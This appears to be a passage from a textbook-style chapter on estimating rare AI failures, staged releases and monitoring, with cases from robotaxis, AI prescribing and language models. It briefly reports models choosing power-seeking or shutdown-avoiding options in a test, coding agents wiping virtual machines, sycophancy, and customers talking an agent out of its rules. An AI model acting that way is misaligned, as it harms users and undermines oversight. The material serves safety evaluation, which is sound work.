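| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 6.14 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 4.09 | 1.7% |

The developer converts the last score back to a probability by calculating e^1.41 = 4.09 and then e^−4.09 = 0.017. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though the behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared if the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries.

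The 1.7% is what Jones and colleagues call worst-query risk, and applies to a single query. They also forecast two other quantities. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula from the start of the section, with a different probability for each query. In the example, the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is about 10%, because thousands of slightly risky queries add to the risk from the worst one.

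The forecast is very sensitive to the top few queries. If the worst of the 1,000 had measured 10^−5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.03%, and at 10^−3 it would be 18%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### How the forecasts did

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents, on which a model should refuse to help. Another model wrote 100,000 requests about each topic. For each request, the researchers measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word within it, because this was quick to calculate. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the versions of those models from before safety training.

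The log-normal baseline, a simpler method used for comparison, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of fitting a line to the ten highest scores.

| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 19-fold | 330-fold |

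For worst-query risk, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within tenfold of the truth. If the 47-fold average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 2,500-fold on average. Many of those errors probably involve negligible probabilities, though. For example, predicting one in a quadrillion when the truth is one in a hundred billion is a 10,000-fold error, but it wouldn't matter to a developer.

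Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Its accuracy also depends on sample size, and with only 100 test queries it did slightly worse than the baseline at forecasting the worst of 10,000 queries.

A fixed sentence is a poor measure of the real risk because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether a key word appeared. The average error fell to about 1.5-fold, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This result is more encouraging because it is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it covers only 10,000 queries.

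The method also had some success forecasting harmful behavior that nobody had requested. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that a company might give a model, such as to act as a health assistant. They then gave the model two-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where none of the tested instructions made the model more likely to choose the bad option than the other one, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the baseline. The gain is modest, and a model's answers to two-choice questions may differ from its behavior in deployment.

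None of these tests forecast a real deployment. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to the 100 million a service might handle in a day would be 100,000-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far. In the worked example, the line would give a worst-query risk of 30%, but the tenfold changes in the top measurement would move that estimate to 1% or 81%. At that distance, the method is better for comparing two versions of a model than for predicting either one's risk.

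### Cheaper and better measurements

The method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and estimating them by sampling takes a lot of compute. To see a one-in-10,000 answer even once, a developer has to sample about 10,000 answers to the same query. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to reduce the compute needed.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average of these weighted counts estimates the real model's failure rate. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing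 even one failure.

They then had a model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Passing a test with one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request. Developers who write their own test queries may miss the wording that causes trouble, which is a good reason to take queries from replayed conversations instead.

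Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst-case risk among 70% of the rewordings using the other 30%. This task was much easier than Jones and colleagues' because the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and both contained rewordings of the same requests.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that does not need this access. The paper applies the method to ten open models and two leading commercial ones to estimate the probability that a prompt would make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

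The paper also explains that ordinary adversarial testing cannot supply this number, because a search for bad prompts can find a failure but does not measure how often users would encounter it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests combining the approaches by estimating individual probabilities directly and using them as inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

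### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that cases are independent, an assumption that fails when one fault affects every copy of a system. In February 2026, the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go announced that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that in early April, Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

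Days of operation would be a better unit than miles for such a common-cause failure, because a thousand cars on one network do not provide a thousand separate tests of it. If a fleet has run for 1,000 days without a general shutdown, the upper bound on its shutdown rate is 3 in 1,000 days, or about one a year, however many cars it has. Test queries may not be independent either. If a team makes 10,000 prompts by changing the names in 100 templates, those prompts may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests.

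The mix of cases also has to stay the same for an estimate to hold. Waymo's safety figures cover surface streets in cities with little snow. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state barred Waymo from all its freeways on 11 November 2026 because its cars kept driving into active construction zones. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar incidents, but the problem returned after the fixes. Waymo said the latest freeway incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Hundreds of millions of safe miles on city streets had not shown whether the cars could handle construction zones on a freeway.

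Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix of queries changes. They point out that attackers adapt to a model's defences and that people find new uses for it as it improves. Drawing the test queries from recent conversations reduces this problem but, as with replay, does not remove it.

Finally, the test has to include some of the dangerous cases. Suppose a model behaves well in common languages but badly in a rare dialect that accounts for one query in 50,000. A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including that dialect. The ten highest scores would almost certainly come from ordinary queries, and the line through them would not reflect the problem. A developer can test such a group separately and weight the result by its share of use, but only if someone already suspects that the group is a problem.

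### Failures nobody has defined

Each of these methods requires a rule for deciding whether an answer is a failure before anyone can count failures or measure an elicitation probability. Before anyone had described calculator hacking, a developer could have checked a million replies from GPT-5.1 for violence, harassment and flattery and found none. The rule of three would then have given a bound of three in a million for those behaviours, but that bound would not have covered calculator hacking.

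Testing more samples will not reveal slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, because each answer might pass on its own. For failures that appear in single answers, a developer can at least keep its old test results and search them again whenever someone describes a new kind of failure.

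## Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a failure affects if testing missed it. The developer releases the system to larger or riskier groups in turn, and decides before each step whether to continue, wait or go back.

Before the first step, the team should settle who gets the system, what to measure, how long to wait, which results stop the release, and who decides. Agreeing on a limit is much easier before anyone knows the result. A team that sees too many complaints the day before an announced launch can usually find a reason to discount some of them.

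For the refund agent in the earlier hazard analysis, a plan might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stage | Who gets it | What the team measures | Minimum wait | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody; staff answer customers while the agent's decisions go into a log | Disagreements with staff | 4 weeks | The agent would refund 20% more than staff do |
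| Random sample | 5% of customers | Complaints, repeated refunds | 2 weeks after the last chat | Complaints reach the alarm level, or one customer gets paid twice |
| One country | Every customer there | Suspended sellers, appeals | 2 months | One seller loses her shop over a courier's delay |
| Everywhere | All customers | All of the above | None | The same limits |

*The Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 statement of research priorities by Song, Xue and colleagues, describes thresholds on measurable indicators as markers for further intervention. The release plan has to name the intervention as well as the threshold. "Investigate" is too weak, because the release can continue during the investigation. A rule such as "No new customers until the head of seller support agrees" is clear enough to follow, and it gives the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on launching on time.

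### What each kind of stage can reveal

Most developers release a system to their own staff first. Internal use quickly exposes crude faults, and with coding agents it can expose serious ones, such as the wiping of virtual machines at OpenAI. But employees know what the system is for and forgive its mistakes, so their experience is a poor guide to how a lonely fourteen-year-old will use a chatbot.

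In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new system receives real cases but the old system or a person still handles them. The team logs the new system's decisions without acting on them, so a bad one does no harm. During a courier strike, the log would show the refund agent offering 40 refunds where staff gave ten. It wouldn't show the shop's suspension unless the team also fed those refunds into a copy of the rating software. It also couldn't show how customers respond to the agent, since they never hear from it.

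A small random sample allows the fairest comparison, because chance alone decides who gets the new version. The comparison can still mislead if it uses a poor measure, as OpenAI found when users in its GPT-4o test preferred the sycophantic model. A small sample can also miss harm that appears only when the system handles every customer. Suppose 5% of customers get the refund agent during the strike. Of the seller's 40 late orders, two would go to the agent and 38 to staff, who refund a quarter of them. She would end the month with about 23 or 24 refunds in 400 orders, or 5.9%, below the 8% at which the software suspends her. If the agent handled every customer, her refund rate would be 13%.

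Volunteers find strange uses and faults faster than anyone else because they look for them. For the same reason, they can't provide a reliable failure rate. The people most likely to be harmed may also never volunteer.

Releasing a system to everyone in a limited region tests how it interacts with its surroundings as well as its users. A robotaxi company that opens in one city can see how its cars interact with the fire service and trams, and how they behave during power cuts. But the findings may not hold in another city, or in the same city once the company has ten times as many cars there.

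Vetted users, such as hospitals or security firms, can try a system that would be dangerous to release to the public. They know their field well enough to recognise subtle errors. But they are also unusually careful, so a good record among them is weak evidence of what careless people will do with the system.

### How large a stage has to be

Suppose the old system draws one complaint per 10,000 conversations, and the team wants to know if the new one is worse. A stage of 100,000 conversations should produce 10 complaints if nothing has changed. The actual count will vary by luck. If complaints arise independently, the chance of exactly k of them when λ are expected is

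e^−λ × λ^k / k!

Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of 16 or more complaints is 4.9% when λ, the expected number, is 10, so an alarm set at 16 has about a 5% false-alarm rate. If the new system has doubled the complaint rate, λ is 20 and the alarm has an 84% chance of catching the increase.

Smaller stages do much worse:

| Conversations | Complaints expected | Alarm at | False alarms | Catches a doubling |
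|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 1 million | 100 | 118 | 4% | Almost always |

If there is no alarm after 10,000 conversations, the team still knows very little about whether complaints doubled. With a million conversations, it could detect even a 30% increase about 86% of the time.

The 5% applies to one measure in one stage. If a team watches 20 independent kinds of complaint, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one alarm will sound in 64% of harmless releases, and people will soon learn to ignore them. Raising the limit from 16 complaints to 20 would reduce that 64% to about 7%, but each alarm would then detect a doubling of the complaint rate only 53% of the time. To reduce false alarms without missing more real problems, the team has to make the stage larger.

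How long a team waits before checking a stage's results matters as much as the stage's size. Suppose a system normally draws about ten complaints per 100,000 conversations, and only three in ten complaints arrive within a day. If the complaint rate has doubled, a team that checks 100,000 conversations after one day will have about six complaints, fewer than the ten it expected. The team should wait long enough for most complaints to arrive, and longer if the harm itself takes time to appear, as a skin reaction to a cream does.

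Counting events works for problems that are common and fairly mild. For severe problems, the release should stop after a single event, because waiting for 16 would be indefensible. By the rule of three, even seeing none in 100,000 conversations is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 100,000.

None of this arithmetic can detect a failure that depends on how many copies of the system are running at once.

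### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo expanded in California by region, with approval at each step. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission let the company charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in August 2023, then added parts of Los Angeles in March 2024 and San José in May 2025. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco by December 2025.

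On Saturday 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. The main outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to the utility, PG&E (Smart Cities Dive, 2025), and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, as drivers should. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

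They worked for the first few hours of this one too. Then, at about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, Waymo (2026) told the state regulator. The assistants fell behind, and cars stood at dark intersections waiting for permission to cross. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) later reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Its report that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times is more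 useful.

A filing by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) describes an ambulance that was dispatched at 5:14 p.m. and encountered a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked firefighters on their way to the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

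Experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and some may have. Waymo's explanation of a backlog fits the evidence better, because nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on without a retrieval crew, which would be hard to explain if they had been disconnected for long. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that badly managed queues can create spiralling delays. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering one car's request may not help until another car has moved.

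### Why a small fleet could not show it

Simple arithmetic shows how the same check can work for years and then fail. The numbers here are illustrative because Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help. Neither have six other companies that a senator asked, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Suppose each car asks for help 0.3 times an hour on an ordinary day and three times an hour in a blackout, and each assistant can answer 60 requests an hour. A new service starts cautiously, with 100 cars and 10 assistants. Later it has 800 cars but only 20 assistants, because the cars have rarely needed help on ordinary days.

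| Situation | Requests per hour | Answers possible per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cars, all in a blackout | 300 | 600 |
| 800 cars, ordinary day | 240 | 1,200 |
| 800 cars, 80 of them in a blackout | 456 | 1,200 |
| 800 cars, all in a blackout | 2,400 | 1,200 |

Requests exceed what the assistants can handle only in the last row. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are stuck in the road and the other 400 are making 1,200 requests an hour. Each request then takes 20 minutes to answer, even though every car behaves exactly as it did when there were 100 of them.

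The danger comes from a growing number of cars that may all need the same help at once, while the company staffs for an average day. This is a common-cause failure, and the company would never have found it by driving more miles on ordinary days. Fleet size alone doesn't cause the problem. If the company had kept one assistant for every ten cars, it would have 80 assistants and plenty of capacity. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

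A simple rehearsal could have revealed this problem. On a quiet night, several hundred parked cars could have sent requests at the same moment while engineers timed the answers. For any staged release, the team should list what all copies of the system share, such as human helpers, a hotline or a payment service, and test each at the load the next stage could produce. It should also record the release size each temporary precaution was designed for, and review the precaution before exceeding that size.

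Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", since California loses power all the time. There had also been warnings beforehand. In a co-written paper from October 2025, the law professor Matthew Wansley urged regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Waymo's hotline, which failed during the blackout, had also failed in a smaller emergency six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, without an effective response.

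### What changed in 2026

Waymo soon fixed the immediate cause. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there don't need to request help at dark signals.

On 4 July, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and robotaxis stalled again, this time because of the crowds. Some cars reportedly ran out of battery power, and some removals took three to four hours because tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that the mayor asked the state to require tests showing that the cars can handle large events. Waymo had fixed the cause of an earlier traffic jam, but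 many cars could still get stuck at once for a different reason.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules the department adopted in April. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and start moving their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The department can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, so it can hold a company at one stage without shutting it down.

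The rules also require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to carry the public. For ordinary cars, each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles. That distance is enough to expose a car that brakes badly or can't read signs, but it is too short to show much about serious crashes. Waymo calculates that human drivers have 0.15 serious crashes per million miles, which works out to 0.0075 in 50,000 miles. Most of the evidence about serious crashes therefore has to come from the safety case that companies must also submit.

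A law signed in September comes closer to addressing the cause of the blackout. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), from July 2028 companies will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions, and must immediately notify cities of a fleetwide failure that could create a hazard. But communications capacity may not be enough. In the example above, a network that could carry 800 sessions would still leave half the fleet waiting if only 20 people were answering. The law also penalizes companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026), which gives them a reason to hire enough people however the capacity rule is interpreted.

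San Francisco had asked for requirements that grow with the size of the fleet, including emergency plans that companies rehearse with city agencies. This is the most useful of the proposals because a tenfold increase in cars would count as a new stage even if the service area stayed the same.

When regulators split authority over a release, evidence from one stage can go unweighed before the next. In August 2026, the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys, and cited the blackout. The commission's staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during disruptions, but they ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for road safety. That department had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before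 the blackout, so it didn't have that evidence when it decided.

A plan also needs a rule for starting again. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and restarted them in July on its own judgement. California banned its freeway driving in November, and according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo must prove to the department that its corrections work before the ban can end.

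### Prescriptions in Utah

In a pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

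The stages include few patients. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and after 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among the 500. That many patients may be enough for acne creams, where the short list limits the damage of a wrong choice, but would be far too few for drugs that can kill.

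Physicians who see the AI's choice first may simply agree with it, so some should choose a treatment before seeing it. A rule based only on patient numbers can also loosen supervision too early. If 500 people signed up in a week, the system would pass the second threshold before anyone knew whether the first patients' skin had improved.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows why it matters whether a stage counts patients or renewals in each drug class. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The pilot covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would provide little more than one case per drug. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says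 a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. If so, the test is much stronger, because good results in other classes can't obscure a fault in handling one.

### Mythos

Utah's pilots begin with ordinary patients under close supervision, whereas Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations in April 2026. It restricted the model because of a leap in its hacking ability, and wanted these organisations to secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump supports keeping the model from the public, but defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them,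 so there is less reason to think the head start was worth much.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. By November, general and restricted access had become a standing arrangement. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which cybersecurity and biomedical organisations can apply to use, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

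The restricted stage was mainly a defence against misuse, and it could reveal only some side effects. Security professionals could report if the model damaged files or overstated its findings, but they couldn't show whether the general version's safeguards would block a nurse's legitimate question about an infection, because they weren't using those safeguards. Changing the safeguards changes the system, so Fable needed its own small stages even though experts had already used a similar model for two months.

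### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI made staged release a familiar idea in AI in 2019. It worried that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive text, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It released the next two in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers, who tested, among other things, how credible people found the output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the process.

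When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it did not stop others from reproducing the full one. Two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own copy in August.

Each step was also irreversible, because OpenAI published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access through its own servers, so it could watch for abuse and cut people off. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended gradual releases as a general strategy in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He argued that a series of smaller steps gives people and institutions time to adapt and developers a chance to learn from real use. This approach is now usually called iterative deployment.

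The best evidence for releasing in stages is that developers have corrected their predictions after seeing how people used their systems. OpenAI had worried most about GPT-3 being used for political disinformation. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) reports that the misuse the company found was much more varied, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. More time in the laboratory would probably not have revealed these uses.

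### Who bears the risk

Critics object that the people who provide these lessons have often not agreed to do so. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, quotes the sponsor of SB 1246 as saying, "Californians should not be used as test subjects for unfinished technology." A volunteer who tries a new chatbot accepts some risk, but the patient waiting for the ambulance on 20 December had not chosen to use a Waymo. Smith points out that first responders in cities such as San Francisco in effect subsidise the development of automated vehicles by spending working time moving them.

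In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman calls the way Utah has set up its experiment "a flawed regulatory playbook" and urges wariness, even though refilling a stable prescription may look like a modest step. The complaint about consent applies less to Utah's pilots than to robotaxis, because the person at risk is mostly the patient who chose the service. Robotaxis also put pedestrians and people who need an ambulance at risk, and those people did not choose the service.

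The defence of releasing early is that withholding a system also harms people. Groups representing blind people and the victims of drunk drivers supported Waymo's expansion, and its cars have a much better record on serious crashes than human drivers. If that record holds, each year of delay means more deaths. This is a strong argument for releasing the cars, but a much weaker one for releasing them before anyone has rehearsed a power cut, because the rehearsal would have delayed the service very little.

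Iterative deployment is easiest to justify when developers can learn something from use that they couldn't learn from an easier test. This was arguably the case with the misuse of GPT-3, but an easier test could have revealed what the blackout did. Iterative deployment also depends on developers acting on what they learn. Dispatchers had already learned about the unanswered hotline in June 2025, and they learned about it again from 31 calls in December.

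Rolling back a release can't undo some harms, such as lost data or a death. A stage that risks irreversible harm, even if it involves fewer people, should therefore require stronger evidence than one whose worst outcome is a refund.

Published weights are the extreme case, because once people have copied them, the developer can't withdraw the model, restore a safeguard that someone has removed or find out how many copies are running. A developer that intends to publish can still offer the model through its own servers for several months first and complete every other stage there. But this won't show the developer what happens when users retrain the model however they like, which they can do once they have the weights.

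## Monitoring a system in use

The last stage of a release, when everyone has the system, has no end date. People keep finding new uses for the system, and suppliers keep changing the software around it. Monitoring means measuring the system repeatedly during this stage. The team counts known problems and also looks for effects that nobody listed, which is harder. A dashboard that tracks only the problems in the hazard analysis will miss any others.

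### Six things to measure

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring, with more than 200 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorted the results into six categories. Here is one possible measurement in each for the refund agent:

| Category | What to measure |
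|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of sampled refunds that follow the written rules |
| Operations | Share of refunds with no payment confirmation after 30 seconds |
| Human factors | How often supervisors approve a refund without opening the chat |
| Security | Chats in which a customer talks the agent into ignoring its rules |
| Compliance | Share of refusals that tell customers about their legal rights |
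| Large-scale impacts | Suspended shops per 1,000 sellers, compared with the months before launch |

During the courier strike, the first five measurements could all look normal, because the agent followed its rules. Only the sixth, impact, would show honest sellers losing their shops. A team is also most likely to leave that one out, because impact is hard to define, and workshop participants were still asking how to do it. The marketplace could fill in the other five rows and believe its monitoring was complete.

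### Grading a random sample

The basic method is to take a random sample of outputs every day and grade them. A random sample can show how common a problem is, whereas complaints show only what somebody noticed and reported. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to track posts that break its rules. A language model typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy, at about 5% of the cost of human review. People wrote these posts, but the same calculation works for a chatbot's replies.

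When a problem is rare, most of the outputs a grader flags can be false alarms. If one output in 10,000 is bad, and the grader catches 90% of the bad outputs but wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones, about 11 of every 12 flagged outputs will be good.

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| In a million | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, about 8%, are correct. A team that reported the share of outputs flagged as the failure rate would give a figure about eleven times too high. Catching every bad output would add ten correct flags, while halving the false-flag rate would remove 500 incorrect ones. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader mainly to avoid false flags.

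If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

= (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001

This recovers the rate of one in 10,000. The team estimates the two error rates from a calibration set of outputs labelled by both people and the grader. A few hundred outputs may be enough for common problems, but for one this rare, a small error in the estimated false-flag rate changes the result greatly. An estimate of 0.09% instead of 0.1% would double the result, and an estimate of 0.11% would push it below zero. To measure that rate to within a tenth, people would have to check nearly 400,000 good outputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses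 in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

Reviewing the flags a second time takes much less work. Suppose people read all 1,090, confirm 95% of the real problems and wrongly confirm 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 real problems and 20 false ones, so 81% of the confirmed flags are right, up from 8% of the original flags. At two minutes per flag, this takes about 36 hours. Using a second language model would save most of that time, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. If it confirmed half of the false flags, only about 15% of the confirmed flags would be right.

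The second review can't recover the ten bad outputs that the grader passed. They are among almost a million others, and a random sample of 1,000 would have a 1% chance of including one. The team can estimate how many bad outputs the grader misses by mixing known bad examples into the outputs it checks, but only for kinds of failure the team already knows about.

Sampling risky cases more heavily also helps find more of the rare problems. Suppose a classifier that needs little compute marks 1% of the million outputs as risky, and these 10,000 contain 60 of the 100 bad ones. A random sample of 10,000 from all the outputs would contain about one bad output, but taking 5,000 from each group would yield about 30. To correct for the uneven sampling, each output from the risky group counts as two in the estimate and each from the rest counts as 198. The estimate is right on average, but on four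 days in five it will be near 60, and on the other days a single bad output found in the larger group can push it to around 260. Pinterest uses a less extreme version, which made rule-breaking posts 6 to 11 times as common in its samples. When a few posts change the estimate a lot, experts review them before anyone accepts the change as real.

Sampling also has a privacy cost, because a machine, and sometimes a stranger, reads conversations that users thought were private.

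### When the grader has no word for the problem

A grader can also detect a problem but have no way to record it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent for taking food and drink orders. They ran scripted conversations for a Singapore coffee brand and had people review the transcripts. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate failed none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

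The grader detected more problems than this suggests. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of these notes described trouble with the customer's cart or with confirming the order. But the scoring form had only three headings, for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the grader put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. It also used that heading for a scripted conversation in which the customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway.

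The gate did not use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes with a keyword search and do not report how many of the notes were correct, so the study is weak evidence on how good such graders are. But it suggests that developers could easily improve a grader by giving it an "other" heading and having someone read the entries every week. A developer that did this might have found calculator hacking before anyone had named the behavior.

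OpenAI monitors its own staff's coding agents in a similar way. IT Brief UK reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as some they hadn't. This result is encouraging but limited, because employees report only what they notice. Even for the kinds of problem they do notice, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 30 and the monitor flagged them all, it could still be missing one in ten problems of those kinds, by the rule of three.

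### Detecting drift

Drift detection compares this month's cases with those from a baseline period to detect distribution shift. It can use totals alone, so it takes little work and reveals little about any one person.

A common measure, which lenders use to check credit models, is the population stability index. For each category of case, the team takes the new share minus the old share, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of new divided by old, and adds up the results. Suppose chats about late deliveries rise from 10% to 25% during the courier strike, damaged goods fall from 30% to 25%, and everything else falls from 60% to 50%:

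0.15 × ln(2.5) − 0.05 × ln(0.833) − 0.10 × ln(0.833) = 0.16

By the usual rule of thumb, an index above 0.1 warrants investigation and one above 0.25 is serious. The strike would raise the index enough to prompt an investigation, and a curious analyst might then find the suspended shops. But the index would also jump every Christmas, when nothing is wrong.

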